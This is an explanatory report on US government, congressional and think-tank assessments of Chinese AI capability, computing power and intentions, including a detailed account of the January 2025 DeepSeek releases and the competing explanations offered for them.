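# US Assessments of Chinese AI and the DeepSeek Shock

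## Who assesses Chinese AI, and what they try to measure

American intelligence agencies, congressional bodies, government testers, think tanks and AI companies publish assessments of Chinese AI. They try to determine how good Chinese AI systems are, how much computing power Chinese developers can get, and what the Chinese government wants from the technology. Officials use the answers to decide which chips American firms may sell to China, and businesses use them to decide whether Chinese software is safe to run.

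DeepSeek is a developer in Hangzhou that publishes its AI models for anyone to download. In late January 2025, markets and politicians reacted to two of those models, V3 and R1, in what became known as the DeepSeek shock.

Test results, chip estimates and interpretations of Beijing's plans are different kinds of claims, and an assessor can get one right and another badly wrong.

### Capability

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train a model by running vast amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computation up front. Inference takes little computation per answer, but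 the total grows with the number of users, so a country could have enough chips to train a strong model but too few to offer it to everyone who wants it.

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their weights and run them on their own machines. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers use them over the internet. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, though people often call them that. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), points out that a fully open-source model comes with its training data, and that most of the "open" models in the paper do not.

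Open weights make assessment much easier because testers in Washington can run DeepSeek's models without asking the company. However, testers cannot tell from the weights what data the models were trained on or how many chips were used to train them.

The testers use benchmarks, which are standard, scored sets of questions or tasks. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) cautions that benchmarks can overstate a model's abilities, especially when they are narrow, flawed or easy to game. A model's training data may also include the questions, if they were online when its developer collected the data. A held-out benchmark guards against this by keeping its questions private.

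A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. "The US frontier" normally means the best models that American labs have released to the public, excluding the stronger ones they keep in-house. Assessors usually measure the lag, which is the number of months between an American model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching the same level. The measured lag depends heavily on whose tests are used. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied about two.

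Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, thinks assessments should track what Chinese systems can do, not how far they lag American ones. Remler argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyberattack campaign by itself endangers the United States whether or not a better American system exists, and that rankings make people complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. That seems right for someone defending a power grid. But much US policy aims to preserve a lead, and judging whether it works requires measuring that lead. The two measures can also diverge, since Chinese models may become more dangerous while falling further behind.

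Neither measure captures adoption. Luong argues that wide use of cheap open models, especially in factories, could give China advantages that would not show up in rankings of the best models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* makes a related point about robots and other machines that run AI, which are increasingly assembled in China. Some assessors may therefore think Chinese AI is winning because they look at how widely it is used, even as others who look at test scores think it trails.

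### Computing power

Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Analysts count it in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. According to Luong's figures for 2025, training Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 33 times as many operations as training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese training run in the comparison.

The chips that matter most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many calculations at once. Few companies can make the best ones. The American firm Nvidia designs them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, according to the USCC glossary. This reliance on a few suppliers gives US export controls their force. The controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Washington began tightening them in October 2022,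 but the rules continue to change. In December 2025 the US government approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip, according to The News International, a Pakistani newspaper.

Outsiders cannot count the chips in Chinese data centers, so analysts infer the number from sales, factory output, company statements and smuggling cases. Smugglers try to hide what they ship. In its 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon said only that smuggling networks had "likely" helped DeepSeek and the electronics company Huawei get American semiconductors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

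Even spending is hard to measure. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China's major cloud companies spent under $40 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China. The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different companies. Both are far below the $350 billion or more that four American companies spent, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

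A high benchmark score does not show that a model's developer had many chips, because the developer may have found a more efficient method or used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation is an ordinary technique with roots in a 2006 academic paper, and labs use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

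### Intention

No test can measure what Beijing intends. Analysts read plans, speeches, budgets and laws, and they watch what officials and companies do.

Translation alone can change an assessment's result. Americans use artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. In 2024 the USCC used a stricter definition, which Luong repeats, requiring AGI to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Luong explains that the usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is looser, referring to AI with broad abilities without using human intelligence as the benchmark. A Chinese official who calls for it may want AI that surpasses everyone, or may want software that works in more than one kind of factory.

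Kyle I. Chan (2026) testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal. A month earlier, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) had stated that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. Both statements can be true, because a government can want to lead the world in using and selling AI without caring much whether anyone builds AGI.

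Conduct is also ambiguous. Chinese companies publish their model weights, but Luong leaves open whether China's overall approach reflects a real preference or an adjustment to circumstances such as scarce chips. Companies may not keep publishing weights. A November 2026 bulletin on the USCC's *Research* page covers proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models. If such rules stopped labs from publishing weights, American testers would also lose their best evidence on capability.

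### The assessors

The law requires U.S. intelligence agencies to send Congress an annual threat assessment. The 2026 edition covers fentanyl, terrorism, missiles and many other subjects, with only a short passage on AI. In it, the agencies call China the most capable competitor in the field but give no figures for models or chips. Because they draw on secret sources, the public sees their conclusions but little of the evidence.

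Congress has required the Pentagon to report yearly on the Chinese military for twenty-five years. The summary of the latest report, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), lists AI as a military technology alongside biotechnology and hypersonic missiles. The Pentagon also has views on commercial AI. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) highlighted its judgment that Beijing has been catching up in generative AI, which creates text and images.

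Congress created the USCC in October 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. Its newest report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on November 18 and includes the AI "tech stack", from chips to applications, among its topics. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes the commission as generally hardline and tending to recommend aggressive measures. Its staff can still publish careful work. Luong, for example, leaves the question of Chinese motives open.

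Congressional committees investigate to legislate, and they write to persuade. Two of them released a joint investigation in November 2026. The House Select Committee on China announced it in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), under a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the full text, which has five findings, many recommendations and a classified annex. One finding is that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That may well be true, but ordinary evaluations could not then prove it, and the public cannot check what is in the annex.

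CAISI runs the models itself. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, and has tested DeepSeek's systems more than once, beginning with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a statement carried by MeriTalk, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick welcomed the first test as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". His enthusiasm does not make the test wrong, but it is a good reason for CAISI to commit to a list of benchmarks in advance, as it did for its later test of V4 Pro.

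Think tanks have more freedom but usually less access. Remler worked on AI policy at the State Department before joining the Center for a New American Security. The funder Coefficient Giving supported *Red Lines*, and the center says it kept full editorial control. Remler complains that the government tests too little and publishes too late. By June 2026, the Commerce Department had published three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release.

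AI companies have information that nobody else has, and a financial stake in the conclusions. According to the USCC glossary, leading American labs coined the phrase "adversarial distillation attack", and Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of carrying out such attacks through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the account records, but they also compete with the labs they accuse. By Luong's figures, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite index in January 2026 at a quarter of the price. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it would like to sell chips to China. Chinese developers also assess their own models, on benchmarks they choose.

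### When an assessment is inflated

Threat inflation means stating a danger more strongly than the evidence available at the time supports. Much of the writing on it concerns the Iraq war. Thrall and Cramer, in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, describe it as an attempt by elites to raise more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify, and they admit that many scholars find the definition imperfect. One difficulty is that disinterested analysts are hard to find. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, reserves the term for people who knowingly exaggerate, as distinct from those who sincerely believe the danger is huge and try to frighten the public into acting, and those who misjudge it. Rosenberg concedes that outsiders can't easily tell people who knowingly exaggerate from those who are sincere.

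It therefore makes sense to compare the claim with the evidence, and to consider motive only if there is separate proof of it. Calling a statement inflated then does not imply that its author lied.

The outcome also matters, but it isn't enough to judge an assessment. Suppose an analyst concludes from good tests that Chinese labs are eighteen months behind, and a month later a lab that nobody was watching releases a model only six months behind. The analyst underestimated Chinese progress, but the mistake was honest. If someone else announces without evidence that China is about to overtake the United States, the claim is inflated even if China then does so. An assessor who ignores signs of Chinese progress because American superiority is pleasant to report makes the opposite error, which is no more excusable.

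*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts at US intelligence agencies to make the most accurate judgments they can, given the information available and its known gaps. They may not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong or change them to suit a policy, and they must distinguish intelligence from assumptions. The directive also assigns probabilities to terms such as "likely" (55 to 80 percent) and "almost certainly" (95 to 99 percent).

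According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the agencies wrote in the 2025 threat assessment that China "almost certainly" has a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The 95 percent is the probability that the strategy exists, not that it will work. If the Pentagon used "likely" as the agencies do when it wrote about smuggled chips, it allowed at least a one-in-five chance that the smuggling had not happened.

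Analysts must also explain how much confidence they have in the basis for a judgment, which is different from how likely the event is. The rules on confidence are weaker. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress demanded clearer statements of uncertainty after the September 11 attacks and the intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, but the directive never defined levels of confidence, and agencies use the term inconsistently. The directive does not cover congressional committees, companies or think tanks.

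There is reason to expect assessments to overstate a threat. Rosenberg argues that politicians are usually punished more for understating a threat than for overstating it, and an agency that exists to fight a threat has a budget to protect. But sometimes the politician who warns of a threat suffers, as Mitt Romney did in 2012 when Barack Obama mocked him for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat. An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is wrong.

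Race language presents AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. It differs from inflation because a speaker can use it while getting every fact right. Luong comes close to it by opening with two countries "locked in a contest" over AI, but then supplies pages of sourced figures. A speaker's claims also have to be judged separately, because in one speech the same official may underestimate Chinese models, be about right on Chinese chips and overestimate Beijing's ambitions.

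## What official US reports have said about Chinese AI

Apart from test results, the main official US statements on Chinese AI are in six documents published between March 2021 and November 2026. The concerns in them shifted from Chinese research and a slow American military in 2021 to American companies building products on Chinese models by late 2026.

### A ten-year warning

The earliest of the six is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*, from March 2021. Congress created the commission in a 2018 defense bill, and The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce appointed the commissioners. The fifteen commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if current trends continued.

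The chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* was more guarded. It acknowledged that the leading indexes of AI progress still put the United States ahead, but said the gap was closing quickly. It gave China "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading center of AI innovation in the coming decade, a phrase vague enough that a reader could defend interpreting it as either 25 percent or 60 percent.

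Most of the evidence was public, and it concerned the ingredients of AI more than finished systems. The commissioners pointed to respected Chinese research papers, venture capital, 5G networks, advances in facial recognition and language software, and many government plans. This evidence shows that China had a large and serious AI industry, but not that it would overtake the United States, which would require estimating how fast both countries were advancing. There was less to compare in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the executive summary does not mention large language models.

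On military matters, the commissioners were as concerned about American slowness as about Chinese strength. They warned that US forces could lose their technical edge within ten years unless they adopted AI faster. They asked the government to double nondefense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. They recommended "targeted disentanglement" in sensitive sectors rather than a complete break, along with a regular dialogue with Beijing on science and technology.

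News coverage was less careful. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) presented Chinese dominance as certain without more US investment, whereas the commission had warned that China might overtake the US.

The forecast runs until 2031, so it can't be judged yet. Even then, a fair judgment may be impossible, because the trends it was based on have changed. American companies went on to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, and Washington restricted China's access to chips. If the United States is still ahead in 2031, the forecast may have been wrong, or the country may have stayed ahead by taking the commissioners' advice.

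### What China wants by 2030

The intelligence agencies have published far less on the subject. The U.S. Intelligence Community's March 2025 threat assessment had one main paragraph on Chinese AI, which began by judging that China almost certainly has a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies gave no source. Their near-certainty covers only the existence of a strategy, which was easy to establish because the Chinese government had published a plan in 2017 with goals for the same year.

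The agencies described a boom in generative AI, with many Chinese models appearing in a short time, and called Chinese companies world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. They named no model or company, although they were writing about seven weeks after the DeepSeek shock. They also wrote that as many as 80 percent of US economic espionage cases involved Chinese entities. That figure dates from 2021 and covers every industry, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese labs build their models.

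The agencies' judgment about chips is more useful because later analysts can check it against what Chinese factories produce. China had made progress on 7-nanometer chips, a generation several years behind the best, using older chip-printing machines that it already owned. The agencies expected China to struggle to make such chips well and in large numbers without the newer machines that ASML sells.

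By March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community had dropped "almost certainly" and said that China "aims" to displace the United States as the "global AI leader", rather than as the most influential AI power. Dropping the qualifier may reflect greater confidence, or it may only have been an edit for length. The two goals also differ, since a country whose models everyone uses could be the most influential AI power without making the best ones.

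Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 18, 2026. In her prepared statement, Gabbard (2026) repeated the two main claims about China almost word for word and added that wide adoption of AI is risky "even if China does completely overtake the U.S." The quoted clause is probably missing a "not".

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared the assessment with earlier editions. In 2024 the agencies wrote about AI helping China or Russia to develop chemical weapons, and about governments using it to repress their own citizens and critics abroad. In 2026 they gave AI much more prominence but said almost nothing about disinformation or election interference. The article also describes an extortion campaign that Gabbard mentioned, in which hackers used an AI tool,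 as "China-run", but in her prepared statement Gabbard blamed only "cyber actors". She may have said more aloud.

### Language models and the Chinese military

In the March 2025 assessment, the agencies judged that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), "probably" plans to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people online and support attack networks. The agencies use "probably" to mean the same as "likely", so this judgment is well short of certainty.

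The Pentagon gave more detail nine months later. According to the passage DefenseScoop quotes, Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with the leading American models in 2024 by making progress on language models, including "reasoning" models that work through a problem in steps. The Pentagon was right that the gap was narrowing, but the passage doesn't give the size of the gap or explain how anyone measured it. It also came out in the last days of 2025, when its information was about a year old.

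The passage also lists military uses for these models, including writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. It notes that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which steers civilian technology to the armed forces, gives the PLA an opportunity to adopt commercial breakthroughs. These are claims about what the PLA could do, but the previous year's edition had a little more evidence of demand. It drew on PLA publications in which researchers complained that the military lacked people who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing propaganda. Generative AI would be an obvious remedy for that shortage.

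Other parts of the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) are firmer. The report assesses that the PLA is almost certainly working to add AI to its wargames. It also describes Spamouflage, an online influence operation linked to China's Ministry of Public Security. In August 2024, Spamouflage accounts tried to spread a fake video of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., taking illegal drugs. Outside researchers can investigate an incident like that, and it shows AI-made material in use. It doesn't show that Chinese models are close to American ones, since making a fake video doesn't require a frontier model.

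### From Chinese labs to American companies

In the 2026 threat assessment, the agencies turned to adoption and wrote that China was using its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships to spread AI at home and abroad. They did not explain how this might put China ahead, but Luong did in *Two Loops*, which the USCC published on March 23, 2026.

In the first loop, which is digital, a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights, and developers around the world download and adapt it. Other labs learn from the adaptations, and the better models that follow attract more users. In the second loop, which runs through factories, a manufacturer uses a small model to inspect parts, and its cameras collect data that isn't available on the internet. Engineers use the data to improve the model, which can then do harder jobs. Small models connect the two loops because they are cheap to adapt and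 don't need the best chips to run. If Luong is right, export controls make it harder for China to train the largest models but do little to slow the factory loop.

Luong's evidence for the first loop is good. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, counted 32 Chinese open models by 2022 and 337 by 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. In August 2025 Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. By the end of the year developers had posted more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models there. Some counts are less reliable. A Chinese government office counted 1,509 Chinese open models, more than four times Epoch's figure, and Luong warns that totals rise sharply when trackers include every adapted version.

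The paper's claim that 80 percent of US startups build on Chinese models is less well supported. It is a "rough estimate" by one partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Investors see the startups that seek funding, and these may differ from the rest.

There is less evidence for the second loop. In Luong's example from Guangdong, AI inspection saved a factory about $140,000 a year. That may be a decent return on the cameras, but it is far from a lasting national advantage. Luong also reports evidence against the loop. China has strict rules on sharing personal data, a cofounder of the Chinese lab Z.ai has called the country's good data "fragmented and scattered", and data centers in some subsidized regions were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

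The USCC's concerns had changed considerably since 2024, when it called for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. Luong worries that the United States could keep the best models and still lose most of the world's users, and with them its influence over technical standards. The paper mostly puts this conditionally, with a "could" or an "if", but its list of key findings is blunter. The findings describe China as having "opted to go all in" on open source and omit Luong's doubt about whether Beijing really chose that course.

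The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China opened a joint investigation in April 2026, a year after the Select Committee's report on DeepSeek, and published the results on November 20. They asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, companies and academics.

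The committees report five findings. First, Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of the use is hard to track. Second, companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. Third, they attribute much of China's apparent progress to copying from American models, a claim that is itself disputed. Fourth, they say Beijing is deliberately spreading open-weight models to make other countries dependent, and has begun to profit from this. Fifth, the risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

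The first two findings are believable, especially since they are awkward for American companies. The records of three firms can show why a business picks a Chinese model, but three firms are too few to establish how many businesses do.

The fourth finding concerns China's intentions, and the evidence for it is mixed. China's State Council, or cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", so Beijing clearly wants Chinese models to spread. The language about creating lasting dependence comes from researchers at a state academy, who may or may not speak for the government. The committees also cite new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. These changes could be the second stage of a plan to make customers dependent and then charge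 them. They could also mean that Chinese companies need revenue and that Chinese officials, like American ones, have grown nervous about giving away powerful technology.

According to the committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. The committees conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security.

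By the committees' own dates, however, the Chinese model lagged the American one by about five months, and the gap had hardly closed. The danger had still grown, because the American model was restricted, while anyone could download the Chinese one and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The committees' case is strong if the emphasis falls on "safely", but it is weak evidence that China has caught up.

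The chairmen's foreword compares the models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE and to drones from DJI. The House intelligence committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small carriers kept buying from them because the products were cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove the equipment. The chairmen argue that AI is worse because a company can rename an adapted model and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from. That makes hidden flaws harder to find, but the comparison is less convincing on dependence. Beijing could withhold the next version of a model, but a company that has already downloaded one can keep running it, and can switch to another if a better one comes along.

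### What outsiders can check

Luong's paper is the easiest of the six documents to check. Its notes list its sources, and anyone can look up downloads on Hugging Face or Epoch's list of models. The 2021 commission also worked largely from public material. The threat assessments are the hardest to check because the public sees only their conclusions. In both years the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the assessments, offered policymakers more detail in a classified setting.

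The House report has a classified annex and public annexes on Zhipu's links to the PLA and on state support for Chinese developers. Any competent laboratory can check the claim about hacking without the classified annex, because Zhipu's model is public and the tests can be repeated.

Agreement among several of the documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Gabbard's statement adds no support to the 2026 assessment, because her own office produced that assessment. Luong and the House committees both rely on NIST for evidence about the security of Chinese models, and both cite Airbnb as an example of an American company that has adopted them. Estimates of China's lag are also repeated secondhand. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* describes a House hearing at which Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, said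 that China's frontier capabilities "are generally considered" about seven months behind. The number may be right, but a lawmaker who repeats it is relaying a general opinion at least two steps removed from the original measurement.

The agreement on capability still has some value as evidence, since the assessments were written at different times and under two presidents. Those that compared the two countries' models or overall progress put the United States ahead with a shrinking lead. The assessments contain much less about computing power, apart from the 2025 judgment on chip factories and Luong's figures on training and spending. Their most confident claims are about China's intentions, but the same public documents support different readings. Chan (2026) pointed to the 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" program and told the Select Committee that Beijing wants AI to "turbocharge" many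 industries. A government could have that goal without caring whether foreigners become dependent on its models.

### The case for sounding the alarm

Some of the people who wrote these reports had a stake in their conclusions. Axios noted that the 2021 commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon. All three companies sell cloud computing, and the commissioners recommended that the government fund cloud computing for AI researchers. House committees want attention and legislation, and the November report makes recommendations for both government and industry. The Chinese embassy also has a stake. Its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, responded to the 2025 assessment by saying that Washington had long "hyped up" the threat to preserve its military dominance, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S.: Intel*.

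Political pressure can also soften reports, since agencies work for the president and are likely to sound less alarmed when the president wants calmer relations with China. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the Pentagon's 2025 report dropped the tone of recent editions and emphasized President Trump's efforts to stabilize relations with Beijing. The report's preface described relations as stronger than they had been in many years. The foreword to the 2026 threat assessment likewise warns against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States. Defense One also connects the missing material on disinformation to politics, noting that the administration had dismantled much of the government's work on the subject.

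The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the latest assessment underestimates America's adversaries, above all on cyberattacks and Taiwan.

The best defense of alarming reports is that these bodies exist to warn, and that missing a threat usually does more harm than raising a false alarm. If missing a real threat would do ten times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to warn whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 percent. An agency that follows this rule is doing its job even though most of its warnings about unlikely threats will be wrong.

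This is a good argument for warning about unlikely dangers, but not for calling them likely. An analyst can write that there is a 10 percent chance of disaster and that the country should prepare for it, then leave Congress to decide how much preparation is worthwhile. If the analyst rounds the 10 percent up to "probably" and Congress then adds its own margin of safety, they have applied the same caution twice. False alarms about AI can also lead to trade restrictions that cost American companies sales, or push both governments to build dangerous systems faster.

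As evidence, the Huawei story has the same limitation. By the chairmen's account, the warning was right and the response came too late. To judge how much weight to give the next warning, Congress would also need a list of warnings about threats that never materialized, and the foreword doesn't include one.

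## The DeepSeek releases of January 2025 and how they were read

DeepSeek began as a side project of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the fund, was buying Nvidia chips by the thousand as early as 2021, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. He founded DeepSeek in 2023, and the House Select Committee on China puts its initial funding at $420 million. He hired new graduates and doctoral students from top Chinese universities and let them choose much of their own work.

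Most Chinese AI companies were then building products on open models from elsewhere, such as Meta's Llama. Liang wanted to design new kinds of models and eventually reach AGI. He thought Chinese companies had enough money but lacked confidence.

### From V2 to the share fall

DeepSeek disrupted its Chinese competitors first. According to Liang, the company's V2 model, released in mid-2024, started a price war that drew in ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

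V3 followed in December 2024. Mok ranks this general-purpose model with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, a figure that many commentators later attributed to R1.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term. The next day Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. Meanwhile, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's free app chart in the United States and 51 other countries.

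On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent, and the company lost $589 billion in market value. American stocks as a whole lost more than $1 trillion, according to *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025). Nvidia's shares rose about 9 percent the next day, which recovered less than half of the loss because the 9 percent applied to a lower price. The full recovery took months, but in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

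The models had not changed over that weekend. R1 had been public for a week, and the V3 cost figure for a month. The fall in share prices shows when investors noticed DeepSeek, but it is poor evidence of how good the models were.

The political reaction was calmer. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also a positive development, because companies might get the same results for less money. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the episode proved Trump was right to revoke President Biden's AI safety rules. Sacks thought the rules had held American companies back while China had nothing similar. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive AI safety rules. Officials in the House of Representatives told congressional offices not to use DeepSeek for official work, and Italy's privacy regulator opened an investigation.

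### What was new about R1

R1 is a reasoning model. It works through problems step by step, which helps most with mathematics and programming. OpenAI had pioneered this kind of model with o1 in September 2024. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, judged R1 roughly equal to o1. According to Mok, it was also 90 percent cheaper and nearly twice as fast, although OpenAI's o1 Pro still gave better answers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat o1 on several benchmarks, but the company had chosen which results to publish.

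By this measure DeepSeek was about four months behind, and Sheehan noted that Chinese companies had taken far longer to match earlier American models. But DeepSeek had come close only to the best model the public could use. OpenAI had not yet released its next reasoning model, o3, which early reports suggested was dramatically better than o1.

The engineering impressed specialists. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, collected reactions from fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. One of them, Sebastian Elbaum, singled out two techniques. DeepSeek's engineers had programmed their chips at a very low level to get around the slow data transfer of the hardware they could get. They had also used reinforcement learning without human intervention, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Another fellow, Sebastian Mallaby, had dined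 with machine learning scientists on the day shares fell and found them excited. The academics among them had ideas but no money to test them, and hoped that cheaper methods would let them compete again.

DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software, whereas OpenAI kept o1 on its own servers. R1 was the first open-weight reasoning model at o1's level, though Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral had already released other open-weight models. Perplexity, an American search company, soon offered a version running on American and European servers, and Microsoft and Nvidia made R1 available to their customers. Sheehan said that anyone with a laptop could download it, but running the full model requires a server full of expensive chips because it has 671 billion parameters.

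The open release also meant that people could use DeepSeek in two ways, and much of the later argument about its dangers applies to only one of them. People who used the app sent their questions to servers in China, as DeepSeek's privacy policy stated. People who ran the weights on their own machines did not have to send DeepSeek anything, although the security firm Ironscales warned them to audit the surrounding code before assuming that no data could leak.

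### How people explained it

Within a week, analysts had offered at least five explanations.

Some concluded that export controls had failed. Rush Doshi, another of the fellows Froman quoted, called this group the "hypers". They argued that DeepSeek had either obtained advanced chips despite the controls or managed without them, and that the controls were a mistake in either case. Kat Duffy, also at the council, feared that Chinese developers were learning from scarcity to make cheap, efficient AI, which most countries want more than they want AGI. Yasir Atalan, a data fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, took a more mixed view in the commentary *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. Atalan thought that controls could not stop Chinese innovation but would limit how widely Chinese companies could offer their services.

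Defenders of the controls replied that the policy hadn't had time to work. Winter-Levy pointed out that the controls had little real effect until October 2023, and that DeepSeek had bought most of its chips while the sales were still legal. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls might need another year or two. Liang had also supported this argument by calling access to chips his company's main constraint. Doshi's "downplayers" defended the controls too, but they argued that DeepSeek must have had a secret supply of advanced chips. That is hard to reconcile with Winter-Levy's defense, which depends on DeepSeek having bought most of its chips legally.

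Investors worried that if a small company could train a leading model cheaply, the hundreds of billions of dollars in American spending on data centers might never pay off. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that the selloff reflected a belief that a "fast follower" could capture much of the benefit without paying to be first, and that nobody yet knew whether this was true. Sheehan, Atalan and Mok all raised the opposite possibility, that cheaper AI could increase demand for Nvidia's chips. When a resource becomes cheaper to use, people often use so much more of it that total consumption rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

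A fourth explanation was that DeepSeek had copied others' work. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. Michael Horowitz, a fellow at the council, largely assumed the copying had happened and concluded that being first with this generation of models might give the leaders only a limited advantage. By contrast, Omaar argued in *DeepSeek Is a Reality Check Washington Can’t Afford to Get Wrong* that Chinese startups were doing original research and that DeepSeek was one of several strong companies.

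These four explanations are more compatible than they sounded at the time. DeepSeek could have bought most of its chips legally, smuggled some, learned from OpenAI's outputs and still found real efficiencies. Evidence on each took months to accumulate, but most of the evidence on the fifth explanation, that Beijing had arranged the timing, was available immediately.

### Did Beijing choose the date?

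Atalan wrote in the CSIS commentary that the releases were "likely to be orchestrated by the Chinese government". Atalan's evidence was that three other Chinese labs had also announced models just before the Lunar New Year, each claiming to match or beat o1. Omaar added that Liang attended a symposium held by China's premier, Li Qiang, on the day DeepSeek released R1, and that R1 came out one day before Trump announced Stargate. Omaar took the release as a statement from Beijing about its own progress, made while Washington was resetting its AI policy.

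The timing has simpler explanations. The Lunar New Year fell on January 29 in 2025, and much of China stops work for it. Mok described DeepSeek's headquarters as deserted over the holiday. A lab with a finished model had good reason to release it before everyone left. The labs had also all started from the same point, after OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reasoning models worked. Sheehan said that when one lab makes a breakthrough, many others usually follow soon after. Omaar counted more than 250 generative AI startups in China. With that many companies working on similar problems, it isn't surprising that four made announcements in the same few weeks.

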